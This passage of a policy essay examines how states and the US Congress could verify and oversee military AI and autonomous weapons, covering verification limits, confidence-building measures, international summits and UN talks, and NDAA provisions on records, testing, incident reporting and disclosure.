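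Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code calculated from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered it. A matching code at the next inspection would show that the file was the same, but not that the drone had been running it in the meantime or that the army had no second version stored elsewhere.

Military software is also hard to detect because it can run on ordinary hardware. Satellites can find a missile silo, but a data centre that trains targeting software looks like one that trains a chatbot, and a commercial drone can become a weapon with a new program and a small explosive. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when inspectors can't easily distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology is spread widely through a country's armed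 forces and economy. AI has both properties, so inspectors checking an agreement would have to look almost everywhere and would learn a great deal unrelated to it.

Giving a rival a copy of a neural network is also more dangerous than letting it look at a tank. The rival could test millions of paint patterns against the copy until it found one that made the network classify launchers as buses. The inspected state might retrain the network right after the inspection, which would protect its drones but make the inspection out of date.

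These problems are worst for agreements about what a program does. States could still verify limits on things they can see, such as the number of large armed drones or how close they fly to a border. Such limits would restrain some dangerous behaviour without revealing whether a person or a program was in control.

### Openness that reveals less

States can share some information without letting anyone inspect their weapons, and policy is the easiest to share. Britain, for example, has published a description of how its lawyers review new weapons, though not their findings about individual ones. Australia has brought government experts together to compare how they review autonomous weapons, most recently in Geneva in March 2025. If one country learns that another retests each weapon after a major update, it can copy the procedure, or at least ask whether the other follows it.

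States could also share their testing methods. An army might explain how it checks whether a detector works in fog or resists decoys, but keep the scores secret. Marijan reports growing recognition that such exchanges could build confidence, although governments disagree about how much detail to give. Exchanges are particularly useful between countries with very different technical resources, because a poorly tested weapon could start a clash that neither side intended. They also carry a risk, because a test that helps a rival prevent accidental drone attacks may also make its deliberate attacks more effective.

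In the Vienna Document, European states, the United States, Canada and Russia promised to give 42 days' notice of most military exercises involving at least 9,000 troops. An exercise with 5,000 autonomous drones and 200 operators would fall far below that threshold, so a similar agreement for AI would have to count machines as well as soldiers.

Governments can also tell each other about accidents. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules and signals to keep their ships from colliding or appearing to attack. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. If a drone strayed across a border because of a software fault, its owner could say so at once through an agreed channel, without explaining the fault.

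Marijan cites the political scientist James Marquardt, who argues that powerful states promote transparency when it serves their own strategy. A country with good satellites can ask others to publish more, knowing that it already sees much of what they hide and that they see less of its forces. Weaker states may suspect this motive behind a transparency proposal even when the information would help everyone.

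### Can a statement help if nobody can verify it?

The case for these measures is that a commander who knows how a rival normally behaves is less likely to mistake an accident or an exercise for an attack. The main objection is that a government planning an attack can publish excellent policies and send false notices.

Whether an unverified report is useful depends on how often the sender lies. Suppose a neighbour's drones cross a border 100 times, 90 times because of malfunctions and 10 times deliberately, to test the defences. The neighbour reports 81 of the 90 malfunctions and falsely reports 5 of the 10 deliberate crossings as malfunctions. About 6% of the 86 crossings it reports as malfunctions are deliberate, compared with about 36% of the 14 it doesn't report. The defenders can't verify any single report, but they have good reason to treat reported and unreported crossings differently.

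If the neighbour lied about 9 of the 10 deliberate crossings, it would send 90 reports and 10% of them would be false, the same as the share of deliberate crossings overall, so the reports would be worthless. A government has most to gain from lying just before a war, when the other side most needs the truth. In February 2022 Russia said its troops in Belarus were there for an exercise, and days later some of them invaded Ukraine.

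Accurate advance notice can also fail if it doesn't reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket after telling Russia about it in advance. The message didn't reach the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American nuclear missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Autonomous systems could react faster than people can forward a message, so a channel between foreign ministries would be little use unless it also reached the officers supervising those systems.

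Public commitments, like notices, are hard for a rival to verify. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither country can check whether the other has kept this promise. The promise may still help inside each government, because an officer who objects to a proposed system can cite it.

The objection therefore rules out relying on such measures to prove that a state has given up a weapon. It applies less strongly to using them to guard against accidents, where both sides usually want the truth known. Even then, a state should keep its own means of checking, such as radar and satellites.

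### Who has joined the international efforts?

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits are the main meetings on military AI in general, rather than only on autonomous weapons. About 60 countries signed a declaration at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The United States and China signed, but Israel attended without signing and the organisers did not invite Russia, according to Computer Sweden's *Toppmöte om militär AI gav vaga resultat*. In Seoul in 2024, a similar number of countries endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not.

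Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did, according to Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Dawn, 2026). Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate. More countries signed later, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, including Britain, France, Germany, Ukraine and Pakistan.

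The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. The resolution arranged informal exchanges in Geneva, much less than the "dedicated and inclusive process" the UN secretary-general had recommended that August.

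| | United States | China | Russia | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague summit, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Not invited | Did not sign |
| A Coruña summit, 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Not on Spain's list | Not on Spain's list |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against | Against |
| Geneva text on autonomous weapons, September 2026 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

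Governments sometimes vote against a resolution even though they accept its main idea. On the same day, the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems. The United States, Britain and France voted against, although all three had publicly committed to such control in 2022. In October 2026 the United States said the UN was not the right place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. The current administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so it was objecting to the UN as a forum for any discussion of military AI.

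The agreements provide for little disclosure between states. The A Coruña declaration encourages governments to share information about how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security", and each government decides for itself what that allows. A separate American-led declaration of 2023 calls for data sources and design methods that a country's own defence personnel can audit, but it does not give rivals a way to check them.

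### The words that disappeared in Geneva

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons came closest to an agreement on transparency. During the final session, from 31 August to early September 2026, delegates debated a paragraph requiring such weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of some of the discussion, records that Mexico, Peru and Spain wanted to keep explainability and traceability. Ukraine, which has recently had more experience of drone warfare than almost any other country, defended predictability and reliability as "ordinary common sense", because any responsible user would want them.

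Other governments worried about the standard they would have to meet. Australia, France, Singapore and Japan wanted to add a word like "adequately" or "sufficiently". Britain pointed out that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning. It preferred to mention only explainability because it considered traceability closely related, although records alone can't explain a network's mistake.

A delegation from Utrecht University suggested putting the substance of the four terms elsewhere in the text, in case states couldn't agree on the words. For traceability, it proposed that states keep records, such as operational logs, detailed enough to review how a weapon had functioned. An investigator would have found this more useful than the word "traceable", because they could check whether the logs existed.

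Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates to keep all four requirements, but the adopted text mentions none of them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the document, but doesn't identify who wanted the four requirements removed. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

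Some of the substance remained. The chair of the talks said the text's safety measures depend on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. This requirement would help commanders more than investigators.

The talks also considered exchanges between states. A draft from the previous December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), encouraged governments to voluntarily share their practices for legal reviews, "bearing in mind national security considerations or commercial restrictions on proprietary information". Britain thought this exchange was the most valuable part of the draft's paragraph because it could build international confidence in the reviews. Turkey accepted the final report only on the understanding that it would not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to another United Nations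 transcript. Few supporters of transparency had asked for such disclosures, but the statement shows how cautious governments are about even a non-binding text.

### What the November conference changed

By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules. Of these, 70 were among the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, about 55%, but under the convention's consensus rule a single objection can block negotiations. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines. These could still be public, but each government would write its own and judge its own compliance.

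Before the November conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The proposal failed, and the conference agreed only to two more years of work by experts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that procedural disputes also prevented the conference from reviewing how well states were carrying out the existing convention. This was a poor sign for transparency, because such a review is one of the few occasions when governments have to discuss their compliance in front of each other.

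Supporters of a treaty have far more votes in New York, where no single country can block a resolution. In October 2026, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Supporters could eventually write a treaty outside the convention, as other states did for landmines and cluster munitions. It would probably contain stronger language on explainability and records, but the countries with the most advanced military AI might not join, and the treaty couldn't require non-members to disclose anything.

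The next REAIM summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027. In Geneva, the experts will start from the September text, so supporters of explainability and traceability must persuade every party to restore words they have agreed to leave out.

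## Which reforms could inform overseers without exposing secrets?

The Geneva text on autonomous weapons no longer mentions traceability, but a bill in the US Senate would require it of American forces. Other proposals would tell Congress when a risky system enters service, let experts with security clearances see secret test results, or require suppliers to hand over data. None of them would make the Pentagon publish a weapon's weaknesses. Most would work only if the Pentagon had enough testers to produce the information and Congress were willing to withhold money when it didn't arrive.

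### Records and tests in the Senate's 2027 bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), its draft of the 2027 NDAA, on 10 June 2026. Section 1647 would put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into permanent law. Most of the section's wording comes from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's Republican majority accepted it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

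The committee's draft makes it official policy for the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable. Coons and Reed had paired this with "continuous and rigorous human oversight", which the committee softened to "appropriate human oversight".

Under the draft, systems would have to keep records of the data and logic they use to select targets. These records would help investigators reconstruct an attack such as the strike on the school in Minab. Systems would also have to give their operators adequate monitoring data, which could show that a drone had strayed outside its area.

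A record-keeping requirement helps overseers only if they can read the records, and Centcom withheld even its finished report on Minab from other commanders. Congress could give GAO and the Pentagon's inspector general a right to inspect the records.

Because a neural network has no readable "logic" to record, the most useful interpretation would be to keep the image, the software version, the settings and the confidence score, so that engineers could run the case again. Software in a data centre could easily store these records, since 1,000 recommendations in an hour, at 20 megabytes each, would fill only 20 gigabytes. An attack drone usually destroys its log along with its target, so it would have to transmit the record in flight, which jamming can prevent. The draft requires some features, such as a way for operators to supervise a weapon, only "to the maximum extent practicable". If the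 same phrase covers records, drone makers could easily cite it to avoid keeping them.

The draft applies to "artificial intelligence capability" as well as to weapons, so it should cover targeting software like Maven. It sorts AI tools into two risk levels. A weapon belongs in the higher level if its failure would endanger people, but any other AI tool belongs there if it uses legally protected personal data or if its failure would "severely affect" the Pentagon's ability to perform a mission. A detector that mistakes buses for launchers could cause civilian deaths without disrupting the mission, so officials could place it in the lower level.

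Coons and Reed also exempt autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", wording that Pentagon lawyers might use to exclude Maven altogether. Other Democratic bills use clearer language. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *SAM AI Bill* (2026) counts "intelligence support to lethal targeting" as a high-consequence use. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) covers weapon systems whose AI recommends or prioritises targets, and requires accountable individuals for each system.

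The Senate draft would also make the test office responsible for ensuring that systems work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". In the Coons–Reed version, this duty applies no matter how the Pentagon buys the system, so the armed services couldn't avoid scrutiny by choosing a fast-track route. Testers would have to look for unexpected behaviour, check that engineers can quickly retrain a faulty algorithm, and collect data after the first tests to see whether changes have made the system less safe.

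This would be a large improvement on paper, but the administration has proposed cutting the test office's budget by two-thirds. If only a quarter of the Pentagon's 378 AI use cases came under the new rule, the office would have about 95 more systems to check on top of its 173 existing programmes. The approvals could also go out of date. Coons and Reed would let each one last three years and cover any "substantially similar" variant, so a detector updated monthly might go through 36 versions on a single approval.

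### A repository of failures and near misses

Both chambers of Congress want the Pentagon to collect reports of what goes wrong with its AI. The Senate draft would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House version would set up a programme to track and fix AI incidents and security vulnerabilities at every stage from development to operation. The proposals are similar, so this reform has a better chance than most of surviving negotiations between the chambers.

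People in one unit often don't know what people in another have learned, and secrecy is only part of the reason. A repository would help with this. Reports of near misses are especially valuable because near misses are more common than accidents. If operators catch 49 of every 50 buses that a detector marks as launchers, 100 such mistakes will lead to about two wrong strikes, but someone reading the near-miss reports could notice the pattern after five or ten.

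A list of every known fault would be valuable to foreign spies, so the Pentagon would have to keep the details secret and limit who could search them, though it could publish yearly totals. Persuading people to report may be harder. A unit that reports its mistakes will look worse than one that reports none, and officers may fear for their careers. Civil aviation offers a precedent, since American pilots have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA since 1976, and regulators usually waive penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

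Someone also has to act on the reports, which nobody did with the analyst's 2019 remark about the Minab site.

The House and Senate differ more on what should happen before the Pentagon installs a system. The House committee's version would create a framework to speed up the approval and deployment of AI models, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The Senate's version relies more on review and testing beforehand. Congress could adopt both, but faster deployment would make a good incident system more necessary.

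Some of the Senate's other requests are for the wrong information. Section 1643 calls for a yearly briefing on GenAI.mil. The dozen items to be covered include how many people log in, how long their prompts are and how often they return, but not how often the answers are wrong. Legislators who used this briefing to choose between tools would have the same problem as officials who rank projects by usage.

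### Where the 2027 bill stands

The House passed its version on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206. Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate version on 14 July because of the war with Iran and the bill's cost. On 23 July the Senate withdrew the motion to take up the bill, according to BillTrack50 (2026), so the full Senate has never voted on section 1647.

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November and will take over in January. The outgoing Congress is trying to finish the defence bill. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported on 3 December that Senate Republican leader John Thune had taken a procedural step towards combining it with a stopgap spending bill. Thune said the defence bill had "come together" enough to pass and that a text could appear that weekend. But the parties had not agreed on whether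 to block money for offensive operations against Iran, and it wasn't public whether the compromise still included the AI rules.

If Congress doesn't pass a bill by 3 January, both drafts expire and the new Congress must start again. That might help the AI rules, since Democrats wrote most of them. It would also give the Pentagon more time to rewrite its own policy. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that a provision by Senator Mark Kelly would put the main requirement of Directive 3000.09 into law and effectively override any move to remove humans from the decision to kill.

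Some officials think policy needs to change too often to be fixed in law. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, Emil Michael told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating" because of new threats and lessons from Iran, and that it should change more often. The need for frequent change is a good reason to keep error rates and test procedures out of a statute, but a weaker argument against a legal duty to keep records and report failures, which would make sense whatever the technology.

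### What the 2026 law already requires

Congress has already written some AI rules for intelligence agencies into the 2026 NDAA, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025 (NTD, *Trump Signs $901 Billion Defense Bill Into Law*, 2025). Toh (2025) explains in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* that section 6602 requires the heads of these agencies to track the AI they buy or build and evaluate it on criteria including efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, lawfulness and trustworthiness. Section 6603 requires similar testing standards and benchmarks when agencies use widely available models such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Some military AI should fall under these rules, because several intelligence agencies are part of the Pentagon.

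The law doesn't specify how to measure the criteria. An agency could judge a detector's "efficacy" by how many images it processes or by how many launchers it misses, and only the second would help a commander. The law also makes the heads of the agencies that want to use the AI responsible for evaluating it. Toh says the safeguards could become a box-checking exercise unless agencies write concrete specifications and have reasons to take them seriously.

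Toh calls the law "threadbare" compared with President Biden's 2024 guidance, which named specific risks and provided for independent reviewers and whistleblowers. But Trump rescinded that guidance in June 2026, and no president can repeal sections 6602 and 6603 without Congress.

Section 1061 of the law is much more precise. It requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees whenever it waives Directive 3000.09, which weapons the waiver covers, why it granted the waiver and how long it expects the waiver to last. The committees can check whether a report contains those facts, but they would struggle to judge whether an agency had properly evaluated "trustworthiness". LawAI also notes that the 2026 law established a framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models and a steering committee on the future of AI.

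### Telling Congress about systems that never stop

Deeks's main remedy for the double black box is a statute restricting high-risk uses of AI in national security. According to Patel, the statute would ban AI from nuclear command and control, create a joint congressional committee on AI and require the executive to notify Congress of certain decisions, so legislators would at least learn that a system exists.

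Deeks borrows the notification requirements from two existing laws. One requires the president to approve each covert action in writing and normally to tell the intelligence committees before it begins. The other, the War Powers Resolution of 1973, requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. Both laws can give legislators secret information early without publishing it, and both apply to events with a clear beginning.

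Patel objects that battlefield software runs day and night. If the Pentagon reported every recommendation, Maven could generate 1,000 notices an hour. If it reported only that it had switched Maven on, Congress would learn nothing about later changes. Patel concludes that Congress would have to define which decisions and incidents it wants reported. It could ask for a notice when a system gets a new kind of task or a new underlying model, when it contributes to a serious accident, or when its error rate rises.

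A rule about error rates can turn a continuous process into separate events that must be reported. Suppose 5% of the launcher detector's flags were wrong in testing. Analysts could then check 200 random flags every week, and the Pentagon would have to notify a committee if 18 or more were wrong. If the true rate is still 5%, chance alone will trigger a notice about once in 80 weeks. If the rate has doubled to 10%, the check will trigger a notice in about seven weeks out of ten, so the committee will usually be notified within two weeks. The threshold and the results can stay secret. The main difficulty is finding out which flags were wrong, especially after a strike has destroyed the evidence.

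Coons and Reed's bill would let the defence committees object as well as be notified. The Pentagon could use a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the secretary found it safer than supervised alternatives, told the committees and received no objection from any of them within 30 days. This might not survive a legal challenge, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress generally can't veto executive decisions without passing a law. The Pentagon could therefore argue that a committee's objection was only advice.

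Even well-informed legislators may not understand the information they receive, which is one reason Deeks also wants an expert oversight board. She suggests the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as a possible model. It is an independent body within the executive branch that can see classified information and has already reviewed facial recognition at airports. Similar experts could examine a detector's test results and tell a committee what to ask, without releasing the results. Patel supports the idea but says the existing board would need a much broader mission and far more resources.

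It would also need protection from the president. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the privacy board's three Democratic members, which left it with too few members to take formal decisions. Congress could instead put the experts in GAO, which works for Congress. They would still depend on the Pentagon for access, but a president couldn't disable their office by firing a few people.

### Full details for some, summaries for everyone

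The Pentagon can withhold an entire document because a few passages are sensitive, as it may have done with the F-35 review. Under tiered disclosure, officials would prepare several versions from the start. For the launcher detector, they might look like this:

| Who receives the report | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Cleared testers and auditors | All test results, logs and incident reports |
| Defence committees | Error rates by terrain and weather, serious incidents, waivers |
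| The public | Whether the detector has had a realistic test, when the last one took place, how much the project costs |

If the detector's existence were secret, the public would see it only as part of a total.

Patel suggests publishing unclassified summaries of the lists of high-impact AI that Biden's memorandum required agencies to keep. Congress would first have to require the lists again.

Legislators have already proposed this kind of report. The Senate's 2027 draft would require an unclassified assessment, with an optional classified annex, of how certain AI chips help China's armed forces. Coons and Reed's bill would require a report every year until 2037 on the rules for America's own AI weapons, but only to the defence committees. The bill doesn't require a public version, though legislators could easily add one.

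Officials who write a summary can fill it with generalities or leave out anything embarrassing. To prevent this, Congress could specify the questions the summary must answer, such as "Has the system passed a realistic test?", and have GAO compare the public answers with the full report. To keep an enemy from inferring secrets by combining harmless facts, officials could publish counts instead of names, in categories broad enough that no count describes a single tool.

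### Contracts that guarantee test data

None of these readers can learn much if the supplier keeps the test results to itself. The 2026 law requires the intelligence agencies to develop model contract terms on data rights and on reducing their dependence on proprietary information. Toh notes that the law doesn't require the agencies to use these terms.

The proposals for 2027 go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee says its bill would require contractors to justify restrictions on technical data, instead of requiring the government to justify its need for the data. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reports that both chambers would make "government purpose rights", which include sharing data with other contractors, the default. But the Senate's version is narrower and doesn't address how these rights would apply to commercial suppliers or subcontractors.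 This is a serious gap for AI, because the company that trained a drone's neural network might not have to share anything, even if the drone's manufacturer had to share its manuals.

A contract clause on testing could simply require the supplier to deliver all its test results, including failures, and identify the images it used for training, so that testers could avoid using the same ones. The supplier would also have to let the government test each new version before installing it. Only the government and its testers would need to see this information.

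Suppliers may object that the clause would expose trade secrets, or say they will charge more. The concern about secrets is reasonable for training images, which can be expensive to collect, but the clause wouldn't require source code or training methods. The Pentagon could also let an independent laboratory compare the supplier's images with the government's, so that neither side had to give its collection to the other. A supplier with few competitors could still refuse, but the Pentagon would then at least know before signing that it couldn't properly check what it was buying.

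Congress has been stricter about missile defence. Section 1654 of the 2026 law bars the Pentagon from buying missile interception as a subscription service and allows only government personnel to decide when to fire. Toh points out that the section does not restrict the licensing of surveillance and targeting software, including Maven.

### Enough people to do the tests

Patel wants Congress to set minimum staffing levels for oversight offices, let their staff report directly to congressional committees and perhaps tie their funding to what an agency spends on AI. These changes would reveal no secrets, and they would help produce information that doesn't exist yet, such as the results of tests that nobody has run.

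A minimum number of posts is easy to evade, because posts can be left empty. The Pentagon authorised ten for its Responsible AI Division and filled three. A law would therefore have to count people at work, and even then an office could hire people who didn't understand AI. A fixed share of AI spending would be harder to evade, but the Pentagon's total AI spending isn't known. Congress could instead set the share project by project. For example, 2% of the nearly $1.3 billion planned for Maven would provide about $26 million. Some projects need much less testing than others, so officials should be able to request an exception if they explain it to Congress.

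Testers also need places to work. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee would provide for a central list of government, university and company test facilities and authorise regional test hubs. These measures could shorten waiting times without lowering standards, which should appeal to people who think testing is too slow.

### Would more reports slow the Pentagon down?

Critics of new reporting rules can point to the Senate draft. Sections 1643 to 1646 each require yearly briefings on a different aspect of AI, and section 1646 also requires a notice within 30 days whenever officials change their plans for the models on GenAI.mil. Field finds the Senate more rigid than the House, with many reporting requirements and limits on officials' travel until they meet certain goals.

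This work would partly fall on people who are already too busy. If the Pentagon wrote an annual report on each of its 378 AI use cases, and each took 40 hours, it would need more than eight full-time staff, but the Responsible AI Division has three. Writing the reports might take them away from advising projects. Reports on just the 40 riskiest systems would take one person less than a year, and software could collect much of the information automatically if engineers designed it to.

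Congress could also drop reports that nobody uses, and the Senate draft would repeal some. But one section of the draft would end GAO's duty to review missile defence programmes, just as the Pentagon seeks billions for Golden Dome. That would save auditors time but reduce oversight that Congress is likely to need.

A more fundamental criticism is that the Pentagon can ignore a reporting law. An October 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues that Congress can't legally force the executive to follow its statutes and must rely on appropriations, oversight and even impeachment. According to the article, the administration has responded to parts of the 2026 NDAA by denying that Congress has the authority to limit it, or by refusing to comply. The Pentagon's record on testing fits this account, since by May it had not given Congress the required analysis of its cuts to the test office.

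Legislators who control the money still need reports to know where to cut, so the power to require reports and the power to withhold funds work better together. The Senate draft would limit the travel budget of the under secretary for research and engineering, which would inconvenience him but probably not make him release a damaging test result. Withholding $25 million of a $100 million detector purchase until the test office had seen full results would give the project's managers a much stronger reason to cooperate.

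This condition could delay a weapon that troops urgently need, so it should allow emergency exceptions that officials must explain to Congress. It might also fail if the managers would rather lose a quarter of the money than reveal that the detector doesn't work, although legislators would learn something from that choice. The condition would have to be in an appropriations bill, because the NDAA authorises spending but doesn't provide the money. If Congress is still relying on stopgap funding in January, the new Democratic majority can write such conditions into the 2027 defence funding bill, but it will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.
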